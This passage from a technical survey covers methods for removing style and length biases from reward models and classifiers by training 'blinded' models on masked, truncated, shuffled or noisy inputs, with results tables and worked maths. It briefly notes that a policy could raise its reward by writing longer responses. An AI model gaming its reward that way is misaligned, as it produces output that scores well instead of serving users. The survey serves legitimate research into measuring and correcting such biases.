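| Longer response wins 80% of pairs | Llama, 1B | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| Added pairs with reversed labels | Llama, 1B | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| 300,000 public pairs | Llama, 8B | 72 | 82 |
| 300,000 public pairs | Mistral, 7B | 66 | 75 |

For the second row, they copied some of the pairs, added a request for the longest or shortest possible response, and reversed the label to match. A reward model that ignores prompts gets contradictory labels for the same two responses. Ordinary training did much worse than training on the original pairs alone (52.0%), and selection recovered nearly all of the loss. On the public pairs, selection also beat the data augmentation method of *RRM*, which reached 77% and 70%.

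The reward models were also better at choosing among a policy's outputs. When each picked the best of 32 responses, the win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 45.1% to 48.3%, or from 35.8% to 44.7% with a statistical correction for length. The larger gain after the correction suggests that the new reward model relied less on length.

### Whether a prompt-free score measures style

A large prompt-free gap partly reflects accuracy, though Mao and colleagues call it a prejudice. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false whatever the user asked, so a good reward model should score it lower under any prompt. The same is true of code that doesn't run and of the RM-Bench response that explains Schrödinger's cat by "entanglement".

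A score given without the prompt reflects more of the content when the responses are self-contained. A reader can't check the answer "42" without the question, but a worked solution usually restates the problem, so the reader can check it on its own.

Poliak and colleagues recognised the same ambiguity in their baseline, since a model could use background knowledge to judge some hypotheses, such as "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes" from a science dataset. Their 2018 model probably made little use of such knowledge. In another of their datasets, the hypothesis repeats the whole premise with a pronoun replaced, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The model could see nearly all the content and still scored 50%, no better than guessing. A current language model would probably do much better given the same text.

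Lu and colleagues' decoder reconstructs the prompt from a response. They tested it on 300 pairs of chosen and rejected responses about helpfulness, mathematics and safety. The best version of the decoder rated the chosen response closer to the prompt than a rewrite with the same facts in a different style 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance when comparing the chosen response with the rejected one. Both responses in a pair usually address the request, so their closeness to the prompt doesn't show which is better. In the mathematics pairs, the difference is presumably correctness.

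Subtracting the prompt-free score therefore risks removing credit for correctness. Mao's selection method is safer because it only postpones pairs with a large prompt-free gap. If the reward model already penalises a factual error without the prompt, training on that pair less often does little harm.

### Masking the content words

Prompt masking leaves the response unchanged. Authorship analysis, which tries to establish who wrote a text, has methods for hiding the topic within the text. Without them, a classifier may attribute two documents to the same author because both are about football.

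One such method, text distortion, keeps the most frequent English words and replaces all other words with asterisks, one per word or one per letter. It also masks digits. *POSNoise* (Halvani and Graner, 2020) instead replaces topical words with a symbol for their part of speech. It keeps function words (such as "because", "with" and "you"), common verbs with little meaning of their own (such as "take"), punctuation and interjections. Halvani and Graner tested six authorship methods on seven collections of texts. In 34 of the 42 combinations, POSNoise gave better results than text distortion, with accuracy up to 10% higher.

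The table applies both methods to an invented answer about medicines, assuming that text distortion's word list leaves out "cause" and "serious".

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | No, you should not take 800 mg of ibuprofen with warfarin, because it can cause serious bleeding. |
| Text distortion, one asterisk per letter | `No, you should not take ### ** of ********* with ********, because it can ***** ******* ********.` |
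| POSNoise | `No, you should not take µ # of # with #, because it can Ø @ #.` |

Both masked versions hide the drug names but still show that the answer is no, that it concerns taking an amount of one thing with another, and that a reason follows. Text distortion also preserves the lengths of the two names, nine and eight letters. If the rejected response begins "Yes, you can take", a blinded model can distinguish the two responses by their advice. It can't determine which advice is correct for these drugs, but it can learn that cautious answers tend to be preferred, and in safety data caution is often part of the content.

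Numbers can also reveal content after masking. POSNoise masks digits but keeps numbers written as words, because the choice between digits and words may be a personal habit. In a mathematics response, it would therefore hide "12" but leave "twelve" readable.

Masking content words also hides some of the style it is meant to isolate. "Great question!" becomes `@ #!`, so a model can no longer distinguish flattery from any other adjective and noun. Jargon is also mostly nouns and adjectives, which these methods hide. A blinded model trained on masked text could still pick up sentence length and punctuation, but a correction based on it would leave much of the preference for flattery and jargon in place.

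Halvani and Graner measured success by how well the authorship methods performed. Their results show that the masked text keeps useful information about style, but they don't show how much of the topic remains.

### Cutting off the end of a response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only a fixed share of tokens from the start of both responses in each pair, trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on the shortened responses, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

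| Training dataset | Whole response (%) | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |

Half of each response was enough to match or nearly match the overall accuracy reached with full responses on all three datasets. However, with the first 40% of each Skywork response, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning and fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on chat, so the close match in overall accuracy may be partly a coincidence.

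These results don't show that the reward models learned style. In the paper's own illustration, the user asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and each response states its answer in the first sentence, so cutting the explanation leaves the answer in place. The longer response also stays longer, because both lose the same share of their tokens. This kind of truncation is therefore a poor blinded view. To hide the content, a developer would have to remove the part that states the answer, wherever it occurs.

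The experiment is more informative about what reward models learn from ordinary data. If the second half of each response adds almost nothing to the training signal, a reward model may learn little about detecting errors near the end. Qi and colleagues also warn that training on truncated responses can improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

### Keeping only a few statistics

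A developer can also discard all the text and keep only a short list of measurements. The developer then knows exactly what the blinded model receives, so it is much easier to rule out leaked content.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this approach to check their benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench*. Each chosen response meets a particular user's needs, and the rejected one deliberately ignores them. The same language model wrote both, but the different instructions for each might have left a recognisable difference in style. The researchers trained one simple classifier on the frequencies of 150 function words and another on only five numbers: token count, average sentence length, vocabulary variety, punctuation density and number of sentences.

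The two classifiers scored between 61.4% and 65.0% across the benchmark's three topics, where guessing would give 50%. Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone can't reliably separate the responses, but the margin over guessing isn't negligible. Averaged over the topics, each classifier scored about 64%, while five of the six ready-made reward models that give numerical scores averaged 66% to 71%, and the sixth averaged 54%.

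The comparison slightly favors the classifiers, since they had trained on pairs from the benchmark and the reward models had not. It also doesn't show that the reward models relied on style. When a language model paraphrased all the responses, the reward models' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. Some of the classifiers' success may also come from real differences in quality. Human raters rated the chosen responses more helpful (about 4.9 against 4.4 out of 5), and a more helpful answer may have more sentences.

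Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, went further and predicted labels without using the text. Their main dataset contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled as duplicates or not. For each pair, they counted how often each question appeared in the dataset and how many other questions had been paired with both. These three counts predicted the label with 79.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.6% for a neural network given the text of the questions. This is probably because the dataset's creators had added non-duplicates from another source, and those questions appeared less often.

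Content could not leak into the counts here, so they clearly measured a flaw in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues then showed that a model trained on the text had also learned this flaw. They paired about half a million questions with exact copies of themselves. Every pair was a duplicate, but the model tended to give lower scores to questions that had appeared only once in the training data.

### What a partial-input result can prove

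If a blinded model beats chance on unseen examples, the visible part of the input contains a signal that predicts the label, but that signal isn't necessarily a nuisance. Gururangan and colleagues note that their "easy" examples, the ones the hypothesis-only classifier got right, include real instances of inference, such as inferring that a dog is an animal.

The result also doesn't prove that a model with the full input uses the signal. Showing that requires a separate test, such as Zhang's identical questions or Mao's swapped prompts. Gururangan and colleagues compared how models with the full input performed on the easy examples and on the rest. The best of the three models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. This suggests that the models relied on the giveaways, although the hard examples may also have been harder in other ways.

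Failure proves much less. Feng and colleagues describe a partial-input baseline as a test of one hypothesis, namely that a particular part of the input gives away the label. In one of their artificial datasets, the giveaway needs both parts. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F):

| Premise | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis D | Hypothesis F |
|---|---|---|---|
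| A | implied | neutral | contradicted |
| C | contradicted | implied | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradicted | implied |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so neither sentence alone reveals anything about the label. A model that sees both can look up the label in the table without understanding either sentence.

The model could solve some of the hard examples in the real SNLI data from the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. One hypothesis said that a young boy was crying, and the model correctly classified it as a contradiction once it was also given the word "camera" from the premise. Training captions that ended in "camera" tended to describe smiling children, and crowd workers had contradicted them by writing that the child was crying.

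Removing the examples that a baseline solves doesn't make the remaining data clean, either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer deletes every contradiction containing the word "no", the word then appears mostly with the other two labels and becomes a new clue to them. SWAG, a dataset about choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, uses wrong answers that were selected because they fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger language model that read the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that a dataset that fools one set of weak classifiers may still contain patterns that a stronger model can exploit.

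## Shuffling and noise: destroying order while keeping the words

With masking, a developer has to decide which words carry the content. Shuffling avoids that decision by keeping every word and discarding the order. A shuffled response has the same length, vocabulary and punctuation marks as the original, so a blinded model can still learn that annotators like long answers or technical terms. It should no longer be able to tell what the words mean together. Adding noise is a related technique that keeps the order and blurs each word.

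### Shuffling words in blocks

Unigram shuffling puts all the words of a text in random order. N-gram shuffling cuts the text into blocks of *n* consecutive words and shuffles the blocks, keeping the word order within each block. The table shows one possible shuffle of an invented sentence at each of four block sizes. The slashes mark the cuts and would not be part of a model's input.

| Block size | Text | Possible orders |
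|---|---|---|
| Original | the drug is safe for most adults but not for young children | |
| 4 words | not for young children / the drug is safe / for most adults but | 6 |
| 3 words | adults but not / for young children / the drug is / safe for most | 24 |
| 2 words | not for / the drug / young children / is safe / adults but / for most | 720 |
| 1 word | but safe drug most for the children adults is not young for | 239,500,800 |

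Shuffling "The drug is safe for most adults but not for young children" in blocks of four words leaves the warning "not for young children" intact. With blocks of two, "adults but" still shows that adults come before the "but", so they are the group the drug is safe for. Shuffling single words removes that clue. "The drug is safe for young children but not for most adults" contains the same twelve words, so after shuffling no model can tell the two claims apart.

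Larger blocks also preserve more style. A stock phrase such as "great question" stays intact when text is shuffled in blocks of four words, unless a block boundary splits it, whereas shuffling individual words breaks it into two ordinary words.

Puli and colleagues call a feature global if it depends on how the parts of an input fit together. Shuffling suits tasks where the content is global and the nuisance is local, or visible in a single part. In their example, shuffling can turn "Jon speaks but Bob does not" into "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which reverses who speaks but keeps the word "not", a known nuisance in natural language inference.

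### Shuffling image patches and adding noise

Patch shuffling does the same to images by cutting a picture into small squares and rearranging them. In a photograph of a duck on a lake, the duck's outline breaks up, but most of the squares still show water.

Puli and colleagues measured how recognisable birds remain after shuffling by training classifiers on shuffled copies of photographs in which the background gave no clue to the type of bird. With images 224 pixels wide, accuracy was 86% on intact images, 76% with 112-pixel patches, 64% with 28-pixel patches and 57% with 7-pixel patches, where guessing would give 50%. On the original training data, where the background matched the bird 90% of the time, blinded models given small patches reached at least 85%, so they must have relied mostly on the background. This check requires data in which the nuisance is unrelated to the label, so a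 developer can run it only if they know what the nuisance is.

Noise works differently. In a language model, each token enters the network as a vector called an embedding, and the developer adds a random vector to it:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \sigma\,\xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The number of tokens stays the same, so length survives at any strength. Features that many tokens share also survive, because a model can average the noise away. Suppose a formal tone shifts one entry of the vector by 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. In a single token, the shift is lost in the noise. If 400 tokens share it, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.2, and the shift stands out clearly. Noise should therefore hide a single wrong word while preserving length and tone.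 Unfortunately, it also preserves the topic, which many tokens share as well.

Puli and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain a result with noisy pixels. They had included noise only as a baseline, but it raised accuracy on birds with reversed backgrounds from 68.0% to 82.0%, presumably because the background fills most of the picture and the bird only a few neighbouring patches. Noise was much less reliable with another correction method on similar bird data, where accuracy on the worst-performing group of images fell to 0% at three of the four noise levels they tried. Text embeddings may behave differently from pixels, since a model can probably still identify most tokens through mild noise. The next section describes a reward model that uses noise to train a separate branch on length.

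### Accuracy when the nuisance changes

Puli and colleagues trained blinded models on shuffled inputs and used those models' predictions to correct how a main model learned. They then tested the main model on data in which the nuisance had become misleading.

For the birds, they reversed the backgrounds. For chest X-rays, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and the nuisance was the hospital. In training, 90% of the images of enlarged hearts came from one hospital and 90% of the healthy ones from another, and the test data reversed these proportions. For sentence pairs, they trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, a dataset built to catch models that treat shared words as evidence of implication. For example, "The judge thanked the actor" and "the actor thanked the judge" share all their words, but neither implies the other.

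| Task | How the blinded model is used | Ordinary training (%) | Correction with the nuisance known (%) | Correction with a shuffled view (%) | Block size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, backgrounds reversed | Reweighting | 68.0 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 14 pixels |
| X-rays, hospitals reversed | Reweighting | 65.3 | 81.7 | 77.0 | 14 pixels |
| Sentence pairs (HANS) | Product of experts | 63.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 3 words |
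| Sentence pairs (HANS) | Less weight on pairs it gets right | 63.6 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 3 words |

On the images, shuffling recovered most or nearly all of the benefit of knowing the nuisance. The gains on text were smaller, at 3 to 5 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across repeated runs. Block size made no consistent difference. With blocks of one to four words, accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 66.7% for the product of experts and from 65.0% to 68.5% for the other method. Hiding the premise worked less well than shuffling (64.5% and 65.2%), as one would expect, because it also hides which words the two sentences share.

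Puli and colleagues also tested the models on sentence pairs that people had edited to change the correct label, and here the correction may have reduced accuracy. Models given ordinary training scored 68.8%, while those trained with the method in the last row of the table, with blocks of three words, scored 65.5%. Blocks of three words keep much of the meaning, so the correction may have taught the main model to ignore some of it. The product of experts scored 68.4%, almost the same as ordinary training.

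### Why the auxiliary model needs damaged input

Some debiasing methods train an auxiliary model on intact inputs instead of removing information. They assume that this model will learn the nuisance first because it is easier to learn. They then train the main model with more weight on the examples the auxiliary model gets wrong. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* that this works only when the nuisance is present in nearly every example.

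Researchers usually test such methods on artificial datasets in which every example contains a feature related to the label. In one, every bird appears against a background that suggests its type. Kuang and colleagues define the prevalence of a bias as the share of examples that contain a feature noticeably related to the label. Prevalence is 100% in the standard benchmarks they examined, compared with 8% in a collection of web photographs where skateboards are associated with men, and 15% in a dataset of criminal risk scores.

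When prevalence is low, most examples are neutral, meaning that they contain no biased feature at all. An auxiliary model can do well on them only by learning the content, and it does. One common weighting rule then goes wrong. It gives an example the weight

$$W = \frac{L_{\text{aux}}}{L_{\text{aux}} + L_{\text{main}}},$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ and $L_{\text{main}}$ are the losses of the auxiliary and the main model. Suppose the task is to recognise the ten digits and the main model has a loss of 0.5 on a neutral example. If the auxiliary model has learned to read digits and has a loss of 0.1, the example gets a weight of 0.17. The main model then largely ignores an example that contains only content, which is the best kind to learn from. If the auxiliary model can only guess, its loss is about 2.3 and the weight rises to 0.82.

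Kuang and colleagues therefore damage the auxiliary model's input and leave the rest of the method unchanged. They call this Debias in Destruction. They shuffle patches for most image tasks and words for text. The table shows average accuracy with the weighting rule above, on balanced test data for digits on coloured backgrounds. A biased colour appears with one particular digit 98% of the time.

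| Training data | Ordinary training (%) | Auxiliary model sees intact images (%) | Auxiliary model sees shuffled patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten colours biased | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| One colour biased | 89.8 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
| No colour biased | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |

With an intact auxiliary model, the correction helps when every colour is biased but does severe damage otherwise. Shuffling repairs nearly all of that damage. It doesn't raise average accuracy above ordinary training in the lower two rows, but with one biased colour, accuracy on the digits for which that colour is misleading is 90.5%, compared with 85.2% for ordinary training.

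Shuffling recovered less of the lost accuracy on small photographs of objects. On unbiased data, the intact auxiliary model lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 52.0%, and shuffling raised it to only 57.3%. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to content that survives the shuffle, since objects have texture and colour as well as the shape that defines a digit. Patch size mattered a lot here, unlike in Puli's experiments. When Kuang's team biased one type of image distortion, a patch size of 8 gave 63.1%, while sizes of 2, 4 and 16 gave between 53.7% and 55.4%, about the same as no shuffling.

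Shuffling words had mixed results in tests by Kuang's group. On a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where the nuisance is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women, accuracy on the worst-served group of comments was 50.9% with ordinary training, 59.5% with an auxiliary model trained on intact text and 65.9% with one trained on shuffled text. On MultiNLI, where the nuisance is negation words, ordinary training did best at 76.4%, compared with 73.0% for intact text and 75.7% for shuffled text. Puli and colleagues had found a clear gain on the same task with the same correction method, from 67.9% with ordinary training to 71.3% with intact text and 74.3% with shuffled text. Their shuffled-text result is close to that of Kuang's group, but their figure for ordinary training is more than 8 points lower, which suggests that the gain depends partly on a weak baseline.

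Preference data probably contain both kinds of bias. Two responses almost always differ in length, so a preference for length can affect nearly every pair. Far fewer pairs contain emojis or flattery. An auxiliary reward model trained on intact responses would learn mostly from pairs without these rarer features, so it would learn about content, and the correction would then discount that content.

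### How well models rebuild the order

Shuffling a text keeps all its words, and a language model can often work out their original order. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, gave GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, 43 tokens of text in the correct order followed by seven in an unknown order. The model scored all 5,040 arrangements of the seven and ranked the true order first 83% of the time. Predicting the next word from the most probable arrangement was nearly as accurate as using the original text (35.9% against 38.1%), whereas averaging over random orders gave 14.3%.

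A whole sentence has too many possible word orders to try them all, so Whitammer and colleagues wrote a search algorithm. It starts from a random order, cuts the sentence in up to five places, rearranges the pieces and keeps the result if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. A reconstruction can be fluent but wrong. For example, a sentence about an essay in which Mao developed the ideas of Marx and Lenin became one in which Marx and Lenin developed Mao's. Reconstructions also got worse as sentences got longer. On a scale where 100 means identical to the original, sentences of five to nine words from online reviews scored 81.5 and those of 40 to 49 words scored 24.7. Shuffling the words across a long response should therefore hide much more than shuffling them within each sentence.

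The effect of shuffling also depends on whether it happens before or after tokenization, the step that splits text into the units a model reads. A rare word such as "warfarin" may become several tokens. Shuffling whole words before tokenization keeps those tokens together and in order, but shuffling the tokens afterward scatters them, and the word may disappear.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the difference in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. They used language models that other researchers had trained on ordinary or shuffled text, and trained a probe to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence from the models' internal representations of those words. The probe was right about 81% of the time for the model trained on ordinary text, 65–72% for the one trained on shuffled words and about 50% for one with no information about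 position. The words had been shuffled before they were split into tokens, so the pieces of each word stayed together and the model learned that neighbouring tokens belong together. Shuffling after tokenization removed this signal but left fainter ones. In a short sentence, some words end up next to their original neighbours by chance. Some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", also occur mostly in short sentences, so the length of a sentence gives a hint about where its words belong.

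Recent models can use shuffled text without visibly reconstructing it. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2025 reason through difficult problems, then scrambled each model's written reasoning and gave it back to that model. For mathematics and science problems, the model had to complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is" immediately, so it had little opportunity to solve the problem again. For programming problems, it had to start writing the code immediately. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three models.

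| Reasoning the model sees | Competition mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Graduate-level science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78–91 | 50–63 | 58–79 |
| Words shuffled | 62–90 | 0–31 | 48–70 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1–16 | 13–27 | 27–56 |
| None | 0–4 | 0–22 | 36–47 |

Two of the three models did no worse in mathematics when every word of their reasoning was out of order. Replacing the words with random draws from the same vocabulary left at most 3%, so the information needed for the answer was in the words themselves. In mathematics, shuffling tokens did far more damage than shuffling words, presumably because it broke up the numbers. Shuffling words damaged programs more than other answers because a program's meaning depends on exact order.

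Scrambling the letters inside words only partly hides their meaning from a language model. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that models recover the meaning layer by layer, though less well as the scrambling increases.

Other experiments had less extreme results. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) scrambled fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and asked twelve models to restore them. No model restored more than about 31% when it had to answer directly, and the best result with step-by-step reasoning was 62%. But the models often explained an expression correctly while getting its order wrong. A blinded view made this way would still leak content, because a model needs only the meaning to judge it. Average recovery was 25% for simplified Chinese and 6% for Korean. A Chinese character usually has its own meaning, while a block of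 Korean script represents only a syllable, so scrambling Korean is more like shuffling tokens than shuffling words.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal representations of different models. The similarity between two models was 0.47 when both read the same sentences. It fell to 0.44 when one read paraphrases and to 0.22 when one read the same words scrambled. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer, but in later layers a scrambled sentence remained quite different from the original, so models don't simply restore the original word order.

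### Cases that shuffling handles well or badly

Unigram shuffling makes "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" indistinguishable. A model may guess that the dog did the biting, but it will make the same guess for both, so even a very capable model can't tell which response is right.

The two responses in a real preference pair usually differ in their words as well as their order, and sometimes a single word determines which is better. In the RM-Bench pair about Schrödinger's cat, shuffling leaves "entanglement" and "superposition" readable, so a model with some physics knowledge can still prefer the response with the right word.

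A worked answer to a mathematics problem still contains its final number and intermediate results after its words are shuffled. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer in one model's unshuffled reasoning, accuracy fell from 91% to 73%, so the model could often reconstruct the answer from the other numbers. They also added a false answer to the word-shuffled reasoning, three times as often as the true one appeared. Accuracy was 65%, compared with 62% without the false answers, so the model wasn't simply picking the most frequent number.

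These experiments show that a model can find the answer in shuffled reasoning, which is easier than checking whether the answer is correct. A small blinded model given "70" in one response and "72" in the other may have no basis for choosing. A strong model that is also given the problem can solve it and pick the response with the matching number.

Refusals are recognisable even when their words are shuffled, because "sorry", "can't" and "help" identify them. A blinded model trained on shuffled safety data can therefore learn to prefer refusals of dangerous requests, and subtracting its score will weaken that preference. Kuang and colleagues face a similar problem in their experiments on toxic comments. They assume that toxicity depends on word order and the nuisance on individual words, but an insult is often a single word.

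Lists have the opposite problem, because shuffling can destroy the nuisance itself. Shuffling a whole response scatters its bullet marks through the text. The blinded model can still count them but can't detect that each one began a line, so it can't distinguish a tidy list from a few stray dashes. Puli and colleagues found the same problem in an image task where the background colours depended on their position. Rearranging patches would have destroyed that pattern, so they masked the digit in the centre instead, which raised accuracy from about 52% to 71%.

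Shuffling words within each line preserves the layout but leaves more of the content recoverable. In Chen's experiments, shuffling words across the whole text reduced one model's programming accuracy from 63% to 27%, while shuffling them within lines left it at 66%. Mathematics accuracy stayed between 72% and 91% across the three models. A developer who wants to measure a preference for lists would do better to discard the words and keep only the layout.

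### Scrambled text as unfamiliar input

A developer could skip training a blinded model and ask an existing judge to score shuffled responses, but the judge has seen little scrambled text and may react to it unpredictably. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) showed each of several small judges 60 pairs made up of a short story and the same words in random order. The judges were 7-billion-parameter models from two families, at several stages of training.

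When asked which story was "more creative", one judge, the Zephyr model after training on example answers, chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. When asked which was "better", it chose the intact story 88% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it took "creative" to mean unusual. The other four trained judges chose the intact story in only 40–48% of pairs under the "creative" wording, mostly because they answered "A" whichever story came first. The two base models, not yet trained to act as assistants, chose the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. A judge's score for scrambled text may therefore depend more on the wording of the question or the order of the answers than on a preference for style.

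Training a new model on shuffled responses avoids much of this problem, because scrambled text is then its normal input. It also gives a fairer picture of how much content remains. Whitammer and colleagues tested a classifier trained on ordinary sentence pairs from MultiNLI, and shuffling the words lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 65.5%. When they first used GPT-2 to put the shuffled words back into a probable order, the same classifier scored 79.4%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the classifier hadn't been trained on scrambled sentences, which still contained the information it needed.

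## Using a blinded model to correct the main evaluator

Developers can train a blinded model on masked, shuffled or noisy text, then use its predictions to change what the main evaluator learns. The best-known method is the product of experts, which researchers applied to biased language datasets in 2019 and to reward models in 2023.

### Multiplying probabilities adds scores

Take a preference pair with responses A and B. Let $m$ be the main evaluator's score for A minus its score for B, and let $b$ be the same difference for the blinded model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they give A a probability of $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(b)$ of winning. A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

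$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\sigma(m)\,\sigma(b)}{\sigma(m)\,\sigma(b)+\sigma(-m)\,\sigma(-b)}=\sigma(m+b).$$

The last step follows from $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t)=e^{t}$. A score difference is the logarithm of the odds that A wins (the log-odds), so multiplying the probabilities adds the log-odds.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the blinded model first and freeze it. They then train the main model on the two models' combined prediction, and use only the main model afterwards. For a preference pair that A won, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m+b)$, where $m$ and $b$ are the main and blinded models' log-odds that A wins. The gradient that raises $m$ has size $1-\sigma(m+b)$. If the main model has no preference yet ($m=0$), this size is 0.5 when the blinded model gives A a 50% chance of winning, as in ordinary training, but 0.01 when it gives A 99% and 0.9 when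 it gives A 10%. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed the same method at the same time and describe it as fitting what the blinded model leaves unexplained.

With enough data and a flexible model, training ends when $m+b$ equals the log-odds of the label given the full input, so the main evaluator learns those log-odds minus $b$. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) state this result for any number of labels in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*. The difference reflects only content if the blinded model predicts only from the nuisance, and if content and nuisance are independent given the label. Clark's group assumes this independence, as Puli and colleagues later did.

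### A worked example

Suppose the response with better content wins 80% of pairs, the longer response wins 70%, and the two features are independent given which response won. Before we compare content and length, each response is equally likely to win. Better content then adds $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ to a response's log-odds of winning, and greater length adds $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. A response with both advantages has log-odds of 2.23, or a 90% chance of winning. If one response has better content and the other is longer, the one with better content has log-odds of 0.54, or a 63% chance.

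The table shows what the main evaluator learns with four kinds of blinded view.

| What the blinded model sees | Credit for better content | Credit for greater length |
|---|---|---|
| Length only (clean blinding) | 1.39 | 0 |
| Everything (content leaks completely) | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing (the nuisance is lost) | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Content only | 0 | 0.85 |

As with the reweighting by Puli and colleagues, the correction removes whatever the blinded model has learned.

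Accuracy on similar pairs wouldn't reveal the bias in this example. An evaluator that rewards length still picks the response with better content every time, because 1.39 is more than 0.85. It therefore scores 80% with or without a clean correction. The bias matters when the two responses have equally good content, or when a policy learns to raise its score by writing more.

Suppose content leaks to the blinded model in half of the pairs, and the main evaluator can tell which half. Refusals could cause this because they stay recognisable after shuffling. The blinded model predicts the leaky pairs as well as the full text allows, so the main evaluator learns nothing from them. On the other pairs, it learns the full weight of 1.39 for content and zero for length. Its accuracy is 80% on the clean half and 50% on the leaky half, or 65% overall. If the leaky pairs are refusals, it would judge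 ordinary answers well but couldn't tell a good refusal from a bad one.

If the main evaluator couldn't distinguish the pairs that leak from the rest, it would have to apply one rule to all of them. The best such rule gives about 0.82 for content and 0.06 for length, so the evaluator would still rank responses by content, but less confidently. A leak therefore does more damage when it affects a recognisable type of response. The main evaluator can probably recognise most such types because it reads the full text.

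A developer can also train the main evaluator normally and subtract the blinded score afterwards, which gives the same numbers in this example. *RLPR* (2025) uses a related subtraction to reward reasoning. The reward is the probability of the reference answer after the model has reasoned, minus its probability without reasoning, with negative differences set to 0. If reasoning raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the reward is 0.2. The model still sees the question in the run without reasoning, so the subtraction also removes credit for answers it could have given without reasoning. This is intended, because the reward is meant to measure what the reasoning adds.

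### Giving less weight to predictable pairs

Instead of combining the models' predictions, a developer can multiply each pair's loss by a weight that falls as the blinded model's prediction improves. Clark and colleagues use $1-p$ as a baseline, where $p$ is the probability the blinded model gives to the correct label. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, generalise this to

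$$w=(1-p)^{\gamma}.$$

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues call the method debiased focal loss, after an earlier loss that gives less weight to examples a model already classifies well. They set $\gamma=2$ by default, and Clark's baseline is the case $\gamma=1$.

The difference matters for preference pairs. Because a pair has only two outcomes, these weights make the main evaluator learn the full log-odds minus $\gamma b$. When $\gamma=1$, the result is the same as with a product of experts. In the example, the 70 of 100 pairs that the longer response won get a weight of 0.3, and the other 30 get 0.7. Both groups have a total weight of 21, so length no longer predicts the winner. When $\gamma=2$, the totals are 6.3 and 14.7. The shorter response now wins 70% of the weighted data, and the evaluator learns to prefer short responses as strongly as it would have preferred long ones. If content leaked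 completely into the blinded model, the evaluator would learn to prefer the worse response. Karimi Mahabadi's default comes from experiments that included inference tasks with three labels, where squaring the weight doesn't simply reverse the bias. A developer should check it before using it on preference data.

Reweighting also needs examples that contradict the bias. Clark and colleagues built a dataset in which an added token usually ruled out one of three labels without revealing which of the other two was right. The blinded model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the examples received nearly equal weights. On test data where the token was random, reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while the product of experts reached 77.3%.

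A developer can also reweight preference pairs without a blinded model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Wang et al., 2026) replaces the constant that multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model with a separate value for each pair. This value falls smoothly as a bias score for the chosen response rises, so the reward model learns less from pairs where bias may have influenced the annotator.

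### Blinded models with the wrong confidence

The subtraction works only if the blinded model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the blinded model in the example sees only length but is overconfident, and gives the longer response a 95% chance (log-odds of 2.94) instead of 70%. The main evaluator still learns 1.39 for content, but its credit for length is 0.85 − 2.94 = −2.10. When the better response is also the longer one, the total is −0.71 and the evaluator picks the worse response. The evaluator now has a strong bias toward short answers, even though no content leaked into the blinded model.

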